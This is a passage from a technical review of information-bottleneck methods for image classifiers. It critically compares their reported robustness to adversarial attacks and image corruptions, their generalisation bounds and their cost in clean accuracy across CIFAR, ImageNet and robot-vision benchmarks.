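Wang and colleagues added their penalty to three kinds of adversarial training. The first is the standard PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. The second, TRADES, trains the network to give similar predictions for an image and its adversarial version. The third, MART, gives extra weight to images that the network already misclassifies. Each figure is the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

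| Network | Adversarial training | Alone | With HBaR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.42% | 44.46% | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.38% | 49.43% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 47.97% | 48.21% | 0.24 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | PGD | 47.25% | 47.60% | 0.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 52.71% | 53.53% | 0.82 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | MART | 45.48% | 46.99% | 1.51 |

All six differences are positive, and Wang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2 points, so most are unlikely to be due to chance. But the gains are small. On ResNet-18, switching from PGD training to TRADES gains 5.96 points, nearly six times as much as adding HBaR to PGD training. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, HBaR gained between 0.1 and 0.7 points. The largest effect was on MNIST, where adding HBaR raised the result for PGD training from 86.6% to 91.6%.

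The AutoAttack accuracy in the first row of the table, for the PGD-trained network, is probably more than two points too high, which is twice the gain from HBaR. Wang and colleagues also attacked this network using PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and accuracy fell to 41.17%, below the AutoAttack figure. AutoAttack includes an attack with a similar loss, so it should normally lower accuracy at least as much. Under the Carlini–Wagner loss, HBaR's gain is 0.63 points.

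### Choosing layers and removing channels

HBaR penalises every layer. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, tested whether some layers matter more than others. They wrote their loss with mutual information,

cross-entropy + α Σ I(X;T_l) − β Σ I(Y;T_l),

where T_l is the output of layer l, but they estimated both information terms with HSIC. Apart from the choice of layers, this is the HBaR loss.

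To compare the layers, they trained a separate VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for each part of the architecture and applied the penalty only to that part. They then attacked each network with ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10.

| Part of VGG16 with the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional blocks 1 to 4, one at a time | 89.3–90.5% | at most 0.05% |
| Convolutional block 5 | 89.6% | 8.3% |
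| First fully connected layer | 91.0% | 9.9% |
| Second fully connected layer | 91.0% | 3.3% |
| All layers | 92.0% | 25.6% |
| The last three parts together | 91.0% | 35.9% |

Only the three late parts gave any protection, and penalising them together worked better than penalising every part. This agrees with the argument for deep injection. The pattern was similar on SVHN, where block 5 gave the highest accuracy of any single part, at 16.8%.

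Xu and colleagues report that the defender reaches 35.9% without training on adversarial images. They say it uses no prior knowledge of adversarial examples, but its design did rely on such knowledge, because they chose its three parts by looking at accuracy under PGD.

The second component of IB-RAR is a mask on the last convolutional layer. The method estimates how strongly each channel depends on the label, ranks the channels and sets the lowest 5% to zero. In VGG16, which has 512 channels there, this removes about 26 of them. The mask had a surprisingly large effect:

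| Loss and mask | VGG16 under PGD | ResNet-18 under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.1% | 0% |
| Cross-entropy and mask | 0.2% | 0% |
| Information penalty, no mask | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Information penalty and mask | 35.9% | 5.4% |

Xu and colleagues explain that the penalty separates useful channels from useless ones, and the mask then discards the useless ones along with adversarial noise. But removing one channel in twenty, all with almost no information about the label, nearly triples accuracy in one network and adds only 1.5 points in the other. A real gain in robustness would probably not depend so heavily on the architecture. The mask may mostly make VGG16 harder to fool with this particular attack.

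Xu and colleagues' own adaptive attack supports this suspicion. It runs PGD on the complete training loss, including the information terms, instead of on the cross-entropy alone. Ten steps cut VGG16's accuracy from 35.9% to 15.4%. With 100 steps, accuracy was 22.6%, although a longer attack should do at least as much damage as a shorter one. If an image counted as robust only when it withstood both versions, accuracy would be 15.4% or less. They conclude that IB-RAR is robust to the adaptive attack, which is hard to reconcile with its losing more than half its accuracy. They did not run AutoAttack.

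With adversarial training, the gains again look more reliable but much smaller. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, combining IB-RAR with PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 42.5% to 45.1%. Adding IB-RAR raised accuracy by 0.2 points with TRADES and lowered it by 0.3 points with MART. Under FAB, the gains were 2.0 to 5.2 points. The adaptive attack did not hurt the combined model, which kept 46.0% accuracy. For ResNet-18, the gains under PGD were 0.3 points with PGD training, 0.2 with TRADES and 2.8 with MART.

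The largest gains, on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet-28-10, reflect the weak baseline more than the method. MART alone scored 12.3% under PGD, and IB-RAR raised this to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with MART and no bottleneck, and it kept 29.2% accuracy under the same number of PGD steps. Xu and colleagues trained for only 60 epochs, and their baseline had 39.9% clean accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Wang and colleagues. IB-RAR may have helped a poorly trained network learn faster. Xu and colleagues also observed this on SVHN, where one MART run was stuck at 19.6% accuracy until they used the information penalty for the first epoch.

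The paper argues that the weight α should be a tenth of β, but the values it lists for both networks make α ten times β. Anyone reproducing the work should check these weights.

### An adversary that estimates information

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, also avoid noise, but they keep mutual information and train a second network, T, to estimate it. T learns to give high scores to true pairs of image and code and low scores to mismatched ones. The estimate is the maximum over T of E[T(x,z)] on true pairs minus log E[exp T(x,z)] on mismatched pairs. The encoder minimises the cross-entropy plus β times this estimate. "Adversarial" refers to the opposing objectives of the two networks, since the training uses no adversarial examples. An imperfect T gives an estimate that is too low, so the encoder can reduce the penalty by encoding information in a form that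 T does not detect, instead of removing it. VIB's upper bound does not have this problem. The tests used FGSM, a version of FGSM with a target class, and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the method kept 72.1% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 16.4% for VIB and 7.9% for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, it kept 41.8%, less than the 46.5% of a network with ordinary dropout. Zhai and Zhang did not test PGD, so these figures cannot establish robustness. Their more useful suggestion is a way to choose β. A plot of I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z) bends where further information about the image stops adding information about the label, and in their experiments the β at that bend gave the best accuracy under attack.

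### A causal penalty on top of VIB

CausalIB, the method of Hua and colleagues, keeps VIB's noisy layer and adds a third term to its loss:

−I(Z;Y) + α I(Z;X) + β Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

Here α is the compression weight, and wᵢ is the change in the output when a noise sample rᵢ is added to the features, divided by the size of rᵢ. The new term penalises differences between these ratios, on the theory that features causally linked to the label respond consistently and incidental ones, such as the background, do not. On MNIST with 20 PGD steps at 50/255, accuracy was 0% with neither penalty, 39.0% with the information penalty alone, 16.9% with the causal penalty alone and 53.7% with both. Adversarial training with PGD reached 69.8%. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with CausalIB had an accuracy of 34.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.6% for VIB. Apart from the PGD-trained baseline, the models were trained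 without adversarial examples, so adversarial training cannot explain their scores. The doubts about the strength of the attacks on these noisy models still apply, and Hua and colleagues leave the combination with adversarial training to future work.

### Distilling a robust teacher

Information bottleneck distillation (IBD), the method of Kuang and colleagues, brings adversarial training into the bottleneck itself. As in head distillation, a student learns to imitate a teacher, but here the teacher is a complete network that has already gone through adversarial training. If T denotes the teacher's internal features, the objective is

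maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|T).

This is the CEB objective with T in place of the label. Kuang and colleagues argue that a label is too crude a guide to what a code should contain, since it gives every image in a class the same target, while the teacher's features give each image its own.

The relevance term, I(Z;Y), uses soft labels. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the clean image, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and small values for the rest, instead of the correct class. The compression term treats the student's and the teacher's features as the means of Gaussians with variance 1, without adding any noise to the network. The penalty is then a squared distance, as in CEB, and training pulls the student's features towards the teacher's.

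The two networks may have different numbers of layers, so the method also has to learn which layers to match. It averages each feature map into a short vector and compares every teacher layer i with every student layer j. A softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights A_ij. With adversarial training included, the loss is

(1 − α) CE(s(x), t(x)) + α CE(s(x_adv), t(x)) + β Σᵢⱼ A_ij ‖Tᵢ − Sⱼ‖²,

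where CE is the cross-entropy, s and t are the output probabilities of student and teacher, and Tᵢ and Sⱼ are their features after averaging over channels and resizing to a common size. Kuang and colleagues set α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, so most of the weight falls on adversarial examples. The true label does not appear in the loss at all.

It is doubtful whether the second term compresses anything. A student that copied the teacher's features exactly would incur no penalty, however much information about the image those features contained. CEB exempts only information about the label, whereas IBD exempts everything the teacher kept, an amount Kuang and colleagues do not measure. The term is better described as penalising information that a robust network would leave out.

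The main comparison used a ResNet-18 student and a Wide ResNet-34-10 teacher. All the methods below were trained on adversarial examples. RSLAD is an earlier distillation method that uses the same kind of soft labels but no feature matching. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on the test set, which slightly inflates every method's accuracy. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

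| Method | CIFAR-10, best checkpoint | CIFAR-10, last checkpoint | CIFAR-100, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.73% | 41.58% | 24.01% |
| CEB | 48.87% | 45.85% | 25.36% |
| TRADES | 49.58% | 47.02% | 25.27% |
| HBaR | 49.77% | 48.64% | 26.62% |
| RSLAD | 51.52% | 51.36% | 26.73% |
| IBD | 52.11% | 52.05% | 29.21% |

The last-checkpoint column contains the best evidence that a bottleneck adds something to adversarial training. A network that trains too long on adversarial examples overfits to them, and standard adversarial training lost 6.2 points between its best and last checkpoints. CEB lost 3.0 and HBaR only 1.1. Stopping early avoids most of this loss, though, and at the best checkpoint the advantage over standard adversarial training shrinks to 1.1 points for CEB and 2.0 for HBaR. Kuang and colleagues do not say which form of adversarial training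 they combined with each method. If they added HBaR to TRADES, its gain at the best checkpoint was 0.2 points.

IBD did best in every column. On ImageNet, with a faster form of adversarial training and a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, it kept 27.7% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for RSLAD and 24.8% without distillation. As expected, attacks that don't use gradients did less damage than those that do. For example, Square Attack left 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

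Kuang and colleagues' ablations show where this robustness comes from. The table gives the ResNet-18 student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Version of IBD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.11% |
| Without feature matching | 51.48% |
| Each teacher layer matched to the student layer at the same level | 51.61% |
| True labels in place of soft labels | 48.35% |
| Soft labels from an ordinary, non-robust network | 43.79% |
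| Without adversarial examples for the student | 25.49% |

Removing the feature matching, which is supposed to provide the compression, lowers the score by 0.6 points. The remaining method closely resembles RSLAD and scores almost the same. Using true labels instead of the teacher's soft labels lowers the score by 3.8 points, and training the student only on clean images lowers it by 26.6 points, to 25.49%. Even that result depends partly on adversarial training, because the teacher was adversarially trained. Soft labels from a non-robust network are worse than true labels, so the benefit comes from what the teacher learned from adversarial training, not from the softness of the labels.

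A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. The most robust of the five teachers that Kuang and colleagues tried, a much larger Wide ResNet-76-10, had 64.25% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.96% with this teacher, slightly less than the 53.08% it reached with the standard one. A Wide ResNet-34-10 student improved from 55.65% to 57.12%.

The 64.25% figure dates from 2023, so the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is now at least that high and may well be higher. That figure is 12 points above the best ResNet-18 trained with IBD, a gap eight times the largest gain from adding HBaR to adversarial training on the same data.

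## Does a bottleneck help with corrupted images and with new test images?

The best evidence for bottlenecks comes from tests without an attacker. On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi found that CEB lowered the error rate on ordinary photographs and on photographs corrupted by noise, blur or bad weather. Gradient obfuscation cannot have inflated these scores, because the test images don't depend on any model's gradients. A program corrupts the images once, and every model then classifies the same files.

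Scores can also be too high because training included some of the same corruptions, or because the researchers compared the best of many bottleneck models with a single baseline. A good score is also weak evidence of resistance to attack, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise barely protected their networks against FGSM.

### ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and calibration error

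ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) calls ImageNet-C a standard benchmark and notes that training on one corruption does not generalise to unseen ones.

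The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let E(c,s) be a model's error rate on corruption c at strength s. Then

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(c,s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c,s) ].

If a model misclassifies 45% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 75%, the model scores 60% for fog. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100%. Published pipelines for the benchmark differ slightly, so small differences in mCE between papers mean little.

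ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The photographs expose common weaknesses of ImageNet models, such as relying on a texture that often accompanies a class.

When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), predictions are grouped into bins by confidence (30 bins in Fischer and Alemi's tests). The ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of images in each. Suppose a model classifies 600 images with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and classifies 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

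### CEB on ImageNet

The models are the 86 networks that Fischer and Alemi also attacked with PGD. The table compares the ordinary networks with the standard-decoder CEB models that had the highest clean accuracy. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, CEB | mCE, ordinary | mCE, CEB | ImageNet-A error, ordinary | ImageNet-A error, CEB |
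|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 24.0 | 22.8 | 77.0 | 72.0 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 21.8 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 22.4 | 21.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 20.7 | 19.3 | 57.8 | 53.2 | 84.6 | 82.0 |

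CEB did better in all 18 comparisons. Better clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement on corrupted images. For ResNet-50 without AutoAugment, clean error fell by 1.2 points, while the plain average error over all corruptions fell by 4.0 points, from 60.9% to 56.9%.

Data augmentation helped considerably more than CEB. On ResNet-50, AutoAugment alone lowered mCE by 12.6 points and CEB alone by 5.0. Adding CEB to AutoAugment lowered it by a further 2.3 points, about as much as doubling the network's width did. Unlike widening the network, CEB adds no computation at test time.

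CEB reduced error most on noisy images. Averaged over the six networks, error fell by 5.7 points on impulse noise (random black and white pixels) and by about 5 on Gaussian and shot noise. It fell by 4.8 points on snow and 4.4 on pixelation. The smallest reductions, about 1.8 points each, were on glass blur and brightness changes. CEB did worse than the baseline in only one of 90 comparisons, by 0.1 points, on contrast changes with the ordinary-width ResNet-152 and AutoAugment.

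This pattern fits the idea that a compressed code drops fine detail irrelevant to the label. But the noisy layer, or a penalty that pulls each class together, could also produce it, even if the amount of information in the code doesn't matter. Training a network with the noise but without the penalty would have helped to separate these explanations, but Fischer and Alemi did not do this.

Each CEB entry uses the best of ten values of ρ, chosen by accuracy on the clean test set, while each baseline is a single training run. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of ten equally good models would beat a single run by about 0.3 points by chance. Selection might therefore explain a good part of the smallest clean gain in the table, which is 0.6 points, but probably not the larger gains. It should distort the corruption scores less, since they weren't used to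 choose ρ. Without repeated runs or error bars, the size of individual gains remains uncertain. Without AutoAugment, for example, CEB gained 11.5 points on pixelated images with ResNet-152 but only 1.5 with ResNet-50.

The consistent classifier, which derives its predictions from the class marginals, made little difference. It lowered mCE from 53.2 to 52.6 on the double-width ResNet-152. On the double-width ResNet-50, mCE rose from 57.8 to 57.9 in Fischer and Alemi's table, although they report an improvement for both wide architectures.

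For calibration, Fischer and Alemi compared each baseline with the CEB model closest to it in accuracy, because accuracy strongly affects ECE. For all six networks, the CEB models had lower average ECE on clean images and at all five corruption strengths. This also held for the CEB models with the highest clean accuracy. They give these results only as a plot, and they do not compare CEB with temperature scaling, a standard fix that divides a trained network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out images, so the practical value of the gain is hard to judge.

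### The CIFAR-10 corruption figures

Fischer and Alemi also tested two CEB models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The one with ρ = 5 had an mCE of 61.2 and the more compressed one, with ρ = 0, had 52.0. They call this a dramatic improvement, but there are two problems with it.

AutoAugment's default settings for CIFAR-10 change brightness and contrast, which amounts to training on two of the test corruptions. Fischer and Alemi discovered this only after training and warn against comparing their scores with other published results. The comparison between their own two models is less affected, since both were trained with the same augmentation.

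The harder problem is where the ρ = 0 model came from. All the models with ρ below 1 in their main CIFAR-10 experiment had collapsed to chance, so this one, with an mCE of 52.0, must have come from somewhere else. It may have been a larger network, like the Wide ResNet that Fischer trained at ρ = 0 in his own paper. If so, the difference in network size could explain some or all of the 9.2 points. This test also has no score for an uncompressed network, so it adds little to the ImageNet results.

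### Vision transformers

All of these networks are convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and alternates between attention layers, which pass information between patches, and layers that process each patch separately. Recent work has applied bottleneck ideas to vision transformers, but these methods are less closely related to the original objective.

In *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a pretrained transformer, ViT-B/16, and trained only a classifier and some prompts, which are short learned vectors that the network processes alongside the image patches. To the usual loss they added a penalty on correlations between features, a reward for keeping classes apart, and a term that discourages the balance between the two from getting worse in later layers.

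| Test | Ordinary prompt tuning | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| Corrupted images | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Images from a different domain | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| Few training examples | 66.9% | 70.5% |

The gain on corrupted images is 3.2 points, compared with 0.7 on standard ones. However, the penalty measures redundancy between features, not information about the image. Rotating and rescaling a set of correlated features can make them uncorrelated, and this operation can be reversed, so no information need be lost. Li and colleagues describe their losses as surrogates and do not claim to estimate mutual information. Their ablations measure standard accuracy, so they don't show which of the added terms helped with corruption.

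### A bottleneck adapter for robot vision

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that VLA-Adapter, a leading model of this kind, often failed when they corrupted its camera images. They traced much of the weakness to the projector, a small network that converts the vision encoder's features into inputs for the language model. They replaced the projector with a module they call the IB-Adapter.

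The module works on feature channels, in three steps:

1. For each pair of channels, compute how strongly they vary together across the positions in the image.
2. Scale each result and pass it through a sigmoid, which turns it into a gate between 0 and 1.
3. Transform the features with a small network and mix the channels according to the gates.

The final version adds the module's output, weighted at about 0.3, to the output of an ordinary projector, which preserves the fine spatial detail a robot needs. Training used mild cropping and colour changes but none of the test corruptions.

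On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, both models succeeded about 96% of the time with clean images. Averaged over 18 or 19 kinds of corruption at the three highest strengths, VLA-Adapter's success rate was 58.5% and StableVLA's was 79.1%. The 35.2% improvement that Fu and colleagues report is relative; the difference is 20.6 percentage points. StableVLA also did slightly better than OpenPi-0.5, which has six times as many parameters and averaged 76.2%.

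The gain was much smaller on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, which counts how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes. With corrupted images, the average rose 8.5%, from 1.96 to 2.13. The baselines may explain part of the difference. Fu and colleagues used the published VLA-Adapter weights for LIBERO, but for CALVIN they retrained VLA-Adapter under the same configuration as their own model. They also chose a separate rate for each group of LIBERO tasks at which to switch off the ordinary projector during training.

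They then tested a physical robot on four tasks, such as pouring water and packing a doll into a box. They disturbed the images by adding digital noise and blur, smearing oil on the camera lens, or covering the lens with plastic. On average, these disturbances lowered VLA-Adapter's success rate by 36 percentage points and StableVLA's by 16. Each model had ten trials per task and setting, so a single trial changes a success rate by 10 points. StableVLA's advantage appeared in all four tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

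It is less clear that an information bottleneck produced these results. Fu and colleagues describe no penalty on mutual information during training, and information can still bypass the gates through the ordinary projector. They derive the gating from one update step of a bottleneck objective under simplifying assumptions, but the same derivation allows a softmax in place of the sigmoid, and in their tests the softmax version reached only 62.8% on corrupted LIBERO images. They also expect the gate for an unrelated, noisy channel to be close to zero, but their formula gives 0.5 when two channels are uncorrelated. The experiment is good evidence that changing the projector can make a robot less sensitive to poor images, but only weakly supports the idea that compression is the reason.

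### Accuracy on new, uncorrupted images

Bottlenecks might also help with new images of the same kind as the training images. The clean-error columns for CEB on ImageNet show a gain of between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Alemi and colleagues had reported a smaller gain for VIB on MNIST, where the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the deterministic network.

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is 113 errors instead of 138. Both error rates fall within the 1.1% to 1.8% range that Korshunova and colleagues found when they re-tested classifiers with and without a bottleneck, so the MNIST result alone is weak evidence that a bottleneck helps.

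A recent transformer experiment found no accuracy gain from bottlenecks. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, put a VIB layer after each of the 36 attention heads in a small vision transformer to make the network easier to interpret. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, accuracy rose steadily as more information passed through, from 69.2% without any attention to 78.2% for the unmodified transformer. Even with β = 0, the bottleneck version stayed about one percentage point below the unmodified one. This result does not contradict CEB's, because these bottlenecks restrict the information passed between patches, not what the network as a whole keeps about the image.

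### A bound on the generalisation gap

The theoretical case concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new images and its average loss on the training images. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had conjectured a limit on the gap that grows with 2 to the power I(X;Z):

gap ≤ √[ (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ],

where n is the number of training images and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. For a code of 20 bits and 50,000 images, this gives about 3.2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

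Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues proved a better bound in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* If the encoder does not depend on the training set, for example because it was trained on other data, the main term is proportional to √(I(X;Z|Y)/n). This term has no exponential, and it uses the residual information I(X;Z|Y), which CEB penalises, instead of I(X;Z). With 20 bits of residual information and n = 50,000, the square root is √(20 ln 2 / 50,000), or about 0.017, before multiplication by factors that grow slowly with n.

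This result does not carry over to an encoder trained on the same images. Such an encoder could memorise the training set, output the right class for every image in it, and output class 0 for everything else. With ten classes its code would hold at most 3.3 bits, yet the classifier would fail on most new images. For trained encoders the bound therefore needs another term:

gap ≲ C √[ (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n ].

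Here φ is the encoder, S is the training set, and I(φ;S) is how much information the encoder's weights contain about the training set. C and the terms omitted here depend on the network and the data. One can apply the bound to any layer and take the smallest result. Later layers tend to carry less information about the image, but the encoder up to them includes more trained weights, so I(φ;S) is larger.

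VIB and CEB penalise only the information in the code, not I(φ;S). If the residual information were 10 bits and I(φ;S) were 1,000 bits, removing all the residual information would lower this expression by half a per cent.

The proof assumes a bounded loss, finitely many possible inputs and encoders (as on a digital computer), and new images from the same distribution as the training images. It does not cover fog, sensor noise or an attacker, all of which change that distribution. A small gap doesn't mean a low error rate, since a classifier that always predicts the same class has almost no gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit the gap, but not a necessary one.

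*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the bound depends on two entropies, H(Z|Y) and the entropy of the encoder's weights, rather than on mutual information. This matters for a noisy layer because H(Z|Y) equals I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y), and noise that lowers the first term raises the second. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that H(Z|X,Y) appears in their formula, but point out that it is zero for the usual network without noise at test time. The 2024 paper also reports a failed attempt to derive the claimed rate from the theorem.

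Their experiments support the bound as a predictor of the gap. They trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, weight decay and batch sizes, and estimated the information terms afterwards. Using the smallest value over the layers in each case, they found a correlation with the gap in loss of 0.71 for residual information alone and 0.85 for the sum of both terms. But none of these networks had an imposed bottleneck. If weight decay, for example, reduced both the information and the gap, the correlation would not show that adding a penalty helps.

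### Does ordinary training compress by itself?

A separate dispute concerns networks trained without any penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked the layers of small networks during training and reported that they first gained information about the label and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and argued that such compression helps networks generalise.

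Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They found the compression phase in networks with tanh activations, which flatten out at large inputs, but generally not in networks with ReLU activations, which are far more common in practice. Networks that did not compress could still generalise well. Compression also appeared when they removed the randomness from gradient descent by computing each gradient on the whole training set.

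Part of the disagreement came from estimating the information with binned activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this by adding noise to the activations. They observed compression in several of these noisy networks and traced it to the clustering of codes for inputs from the same class.

Establishing whether ordinary training compresses would not settle whether an imposed bottleneck helps. If ordinary training already compresses, an extra penalty could be redundant or could usefully compress further. If it does not, a penalty could remove harmful detail or something the classifier needs. Kawaguchi and colleagues draw the same distinction, observing that the earlier work assumed compression was beneficial and asked only whether training produces it. Testing whether the penalty helps requires training the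 same network several times with it and several times without it, then comparing the errors on new images.

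## What does the defence cost in accuracy on clean images?

A weak bottleneck lowers clean accuracy little or not at all, while a strong one can reduce a classifier to guessing. Classifiers that remain robust under AutoAttack lose much more clean accuracy than those with only a weak bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, this robustness comes mainly from adversarial training, which lowers the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by about 12 percentage points with or without a bottleneck.

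### Clean accuracy as compression increases

Alemi and colleagues measured the MNIST error of VIB networks with a 256-dimensional bottleneck over a wide range of β, with five training runs at each value. The error was lowest for β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the upper bound on I(Z;X) was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The error rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01, which they attributed to Z carrying fewer than the 3.32 bits needed to distinguish ten classes.

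If the image fully determines the label, the best achievable curve of I(Z;Y) against I(Z;X) rises from the origin with slope 1 until both quantities reach 3.32 bits, then stays flat. Another bit about the image is worth keeping only where the curve is steeper than the weight β. For every β between 0 and 1, the ideal code therefore sits at the corner, where it keeps the label and nothing else. On the measured curve, I(Z;Y) kept rising on the training images but not always on the test images, which is the overfitting already described.

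By this reasoning, β = 0.1 should do no harm on MNIST, and the VIB loss supports this. Suppose the encoder placed the ten class means at equal distances apart, each with a squared length of 20, and used noise of variance 1. The penalty would be 10 nats, which adds 1.0 to the loss at β = 0.1. The cross-entropy would be close to zero, so the total loss would be about 1.0, compared with 2.3 for guessing. A good solution therefore exists at β = 0.1, but training does not find it.

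The two-dimensional bottleneck supports this reading, since its error at β = 0.1 was only 3.44%. The difference may arise at the start of training. With the very small initial noise that Alemi and colleagues used, the penalty at β = 0.1 begins at about 115 for 256 dimensions, whereas with the same noise it would begin at about 0.9 for two dimensions. The first updates to the larger bottleneck would therefore mostly increase the noise, before the decoder had learned to use the code.

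On ImageNet, a variational information bottleneck (VIB) model was more accurate than its deterministic counterpart at intermediate β but lost accuracy at large β. It never quite reached the 80.4% accuracy of the original network, whose stored features it used.

### When learning starts

*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) works out how much compression the IB objective allows before the best solution is to learn nothing. It multiplies the label term by β, so the β values below are the inverses of those in the paper.

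A code that is the same for every image has I(Z;Y) = I(Z;X) = 0, so its objective is zero. Another code does better only if I(Z;Y) is greater than β I(Z;X). The threshold above which no code beats the constant one is therefore the highest ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(Z;X) any code can reach. By the data processing inequality this ratio cannot exceed 1, and the highest ratio is 1 when the image determines the label.

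Wrong labels lower the threshold. For two equally common classes in which a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the formula of Wu and colleagues simplifies to

β < (1 − 2q)².

The coin-flip example from the beginning, with p = 0.1, has the same form and a threshold of 0.64, so it was worth keeping a noisy copy at β = 0.5 but nothing at β = 0.7.

They tested the idea by training VIB networks to separate the MNIST digits 0 and 1 after giving 20% of the images the wrong label. The formula gives a threshold of β = 0.36. Networks with β above 0.31 did no better than guessing, and accuracy jumped just below that value. With much noisier labels, learning sometimes needed a β as small as 0.002.

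Network size also matters, because a network too small to separate the classes behaves as if some images had ambiguous labels. If a small network's limitations had the same effect as 10% wrong labels, its threshold would be 0.64. A larger network with the equivalent of 1% wrong labels would have a threshold of 0.96. Wu and colleagues compared encoders with 128 and 512 units per hidden layer, and the smaller ones needed weaker compression before they learned anything.

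Training can also fail below the threshold. If the code has collapsed, meaning that it is the same for every image, making it depend on the image by a small amount ε increases both information terms only in proportion to ε². The gradient at the collapsed solution is therefore zero, as Wu and colleagues prove, so a network that collapses early may stay collapsed even when a much better solution exists.

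How training approaches the limit may therefore matter a great deal. For CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, Wu and colleagues first trained VIB networks under weak compression, then strengthened it. These networks stayed above chance up to β = 0.954, almost exactly the predicted limit. But a network can beat chance by recognising only some of the images. The threshold depends on the group of images that is easiest to recognise, so a network trained with β just below it may have learned little else.

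### What the collapsed CEB models show

Fischer and Alemi's CEB models on CIFAR-10 all collapsed for ρ below 1. The highest β that worked was 0.27, and the lowest that failed was 0.32. CIFAR-10 labels are nearly unambiguous to a person, so the ideal β threshold for collapse should be close to 1. Even their strongest setting, ρ = −1, corresponds to β = 0.73, so the data cannot explain the collapse. Fischer and Alemi attribute it to limited capacity, which agrees with the theory of Wu and colleagues and with the larger Wide ResNet that Fischer trained successfully at ρ = 0.

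Capacity cannot be the only cause of collapse, though, and chance events early in training must also play a part. When Korshunova and colleagues trained ten seeds at each setting, some runs collapsed at ρ = 1 while others with the same architecture did not.

Leaving out the collapsed runs, as they did, is reasonable for studying the robustness of working models, but it hides the extra training needed to get one. If three runs in ten collapse to 10% accuracy and the other seven reach 92%, a user has to train about 1.4 models for each usable one.

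### Little cost alone, a large cost with adversarial training

Mild bottlenecks without adversarial training hardly change clean accuracy, as the CEB results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed, though removing batch normalisation had already lowered the CIFAR-10 baseline's accuracy by about three points. The robustness gained is doubtful, since most of it disappeared under stronger attacks.

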